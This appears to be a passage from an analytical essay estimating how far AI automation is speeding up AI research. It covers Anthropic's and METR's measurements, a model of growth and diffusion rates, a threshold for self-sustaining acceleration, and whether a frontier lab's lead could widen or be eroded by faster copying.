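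Researchers' use of agents has grown faster than the agents' success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August. The October figure was $2,400, four times as much, which is consistent with the growth rate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. For comparison, a junior research scientist's salary of $350,000 comes to about $1,400 per working day. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. It also found that researchers were running more experiments than ever, but noted that they had more compute.

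By Anthropic's measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into a few hundred categories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

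The index weights tasks by the human time they take. If those 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, the same staff could therefore do at most 1.35 times as much work. Any larger speed-up has to come from the much bigger share of work on which Claude collaborates, or from better ideas.

An outside estimate is higher. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes their findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

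A 1.9-fold speed-up is still far from the threshold. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and compute still quadruples every year, that speed-up would mean g has risen from 1.1 to about 3.3. Even the top of METR's interval would put g at about 5.6, less than half the threshold of 12. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise concludes that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

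There is also disagreement about how much faster research labor must become to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and estimates that labor would need to be only about five times faster. If Redwood is right, a company could be close to doubling its pace while its own calculation showed it was far from doing so.

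### One company's speed and its lead over others

None of these figures measures one developer's lead over another. OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's 26% describe how each company works, and they are not comparable with each other. A rival using equally good models could have automated just as much of its work without publishing anything. If every developer doubled its pace at the same time, the ratio between them might not change.

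Mink, writing for The Rundown AI, suggests that frontier companies may benefit from early access to strong models and large budgets for running them, but that the size of the advantage is hard to measure. The equations represent these two factors separately, as the delay before others can use a model and the compute ratio. Estimating their effect would require knowing how productive a follower's researchers are with the models they can get. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that almost all evidence on automated research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

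METR came closest to comparing developers. When it included models from all developers in its calculation, the speed-up was 1.4-fold instead of 1.9-fold. This could mean that Anthropic was extending its lead over other developers, but METR offers two other explanations: its data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than other developers do.

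There is better evidence that leaders think their research knowledge is worth protecting. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic therefore believes that some of what it knows is private and useful to rivals, as self-generated progress requires. The redactions don't show how long rivals would take to discover the same things.

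### Faster copying

The threshold of 12 holds only if the diffusion rate stays the same while research becomes many times faster. But AI systems that can do research can also read papers, rebuild methods from partial descriptions and work out why a rival's model behaves as it does. If copying sped up along with discovery, a follower could keep up however fast research became.

If δ rises in proportion to g, a head start fades however fast progress becomes. δ is now 1.2 at a g of 1.1, so it would always be about 1.1 × g, while the feedback with p at 0.6 and b at 0.5 is only 0.1 × g. Both are multiples of g, so δ is larger at any growth rate. If δ rises only with the square root of g, the threshold still exists, but progress would have to be about 120 times as fast as today to reach it, instead of eleven times.

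There is some evidence that AI has become much better at reproducing a published paper's results when given its code and data. On CORE-Bench, which tests this skill, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But a follower trying to copy a leader's unpublished methods rarely has the code and data behind them, and CORE-Bench does not measure the much harder task of reconstructing a method without them.

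Automation could also make methods leak more slowly. If AI systems discover most methods, fewer employees will know any given method and be able to take it to a new job. A company can also keep records on its own servers more easily than it can stop staff from leaving. The remaining leaks would still depend on people, as Kokotajlo argued, so they would speed up less than research.

If AI systems do the copying, they would also run on the follower's own models and chips, unless it can use the leader's. A follower with a tenth of the compute and worse models would copy more slowly than the leader could in its place, so δ would rise by a smaller factor than the leader's pace. Access to the leader's models would speed up both the follower's own discoveries and its copying, but it would not help the follower test a method that needs more chips than it has.
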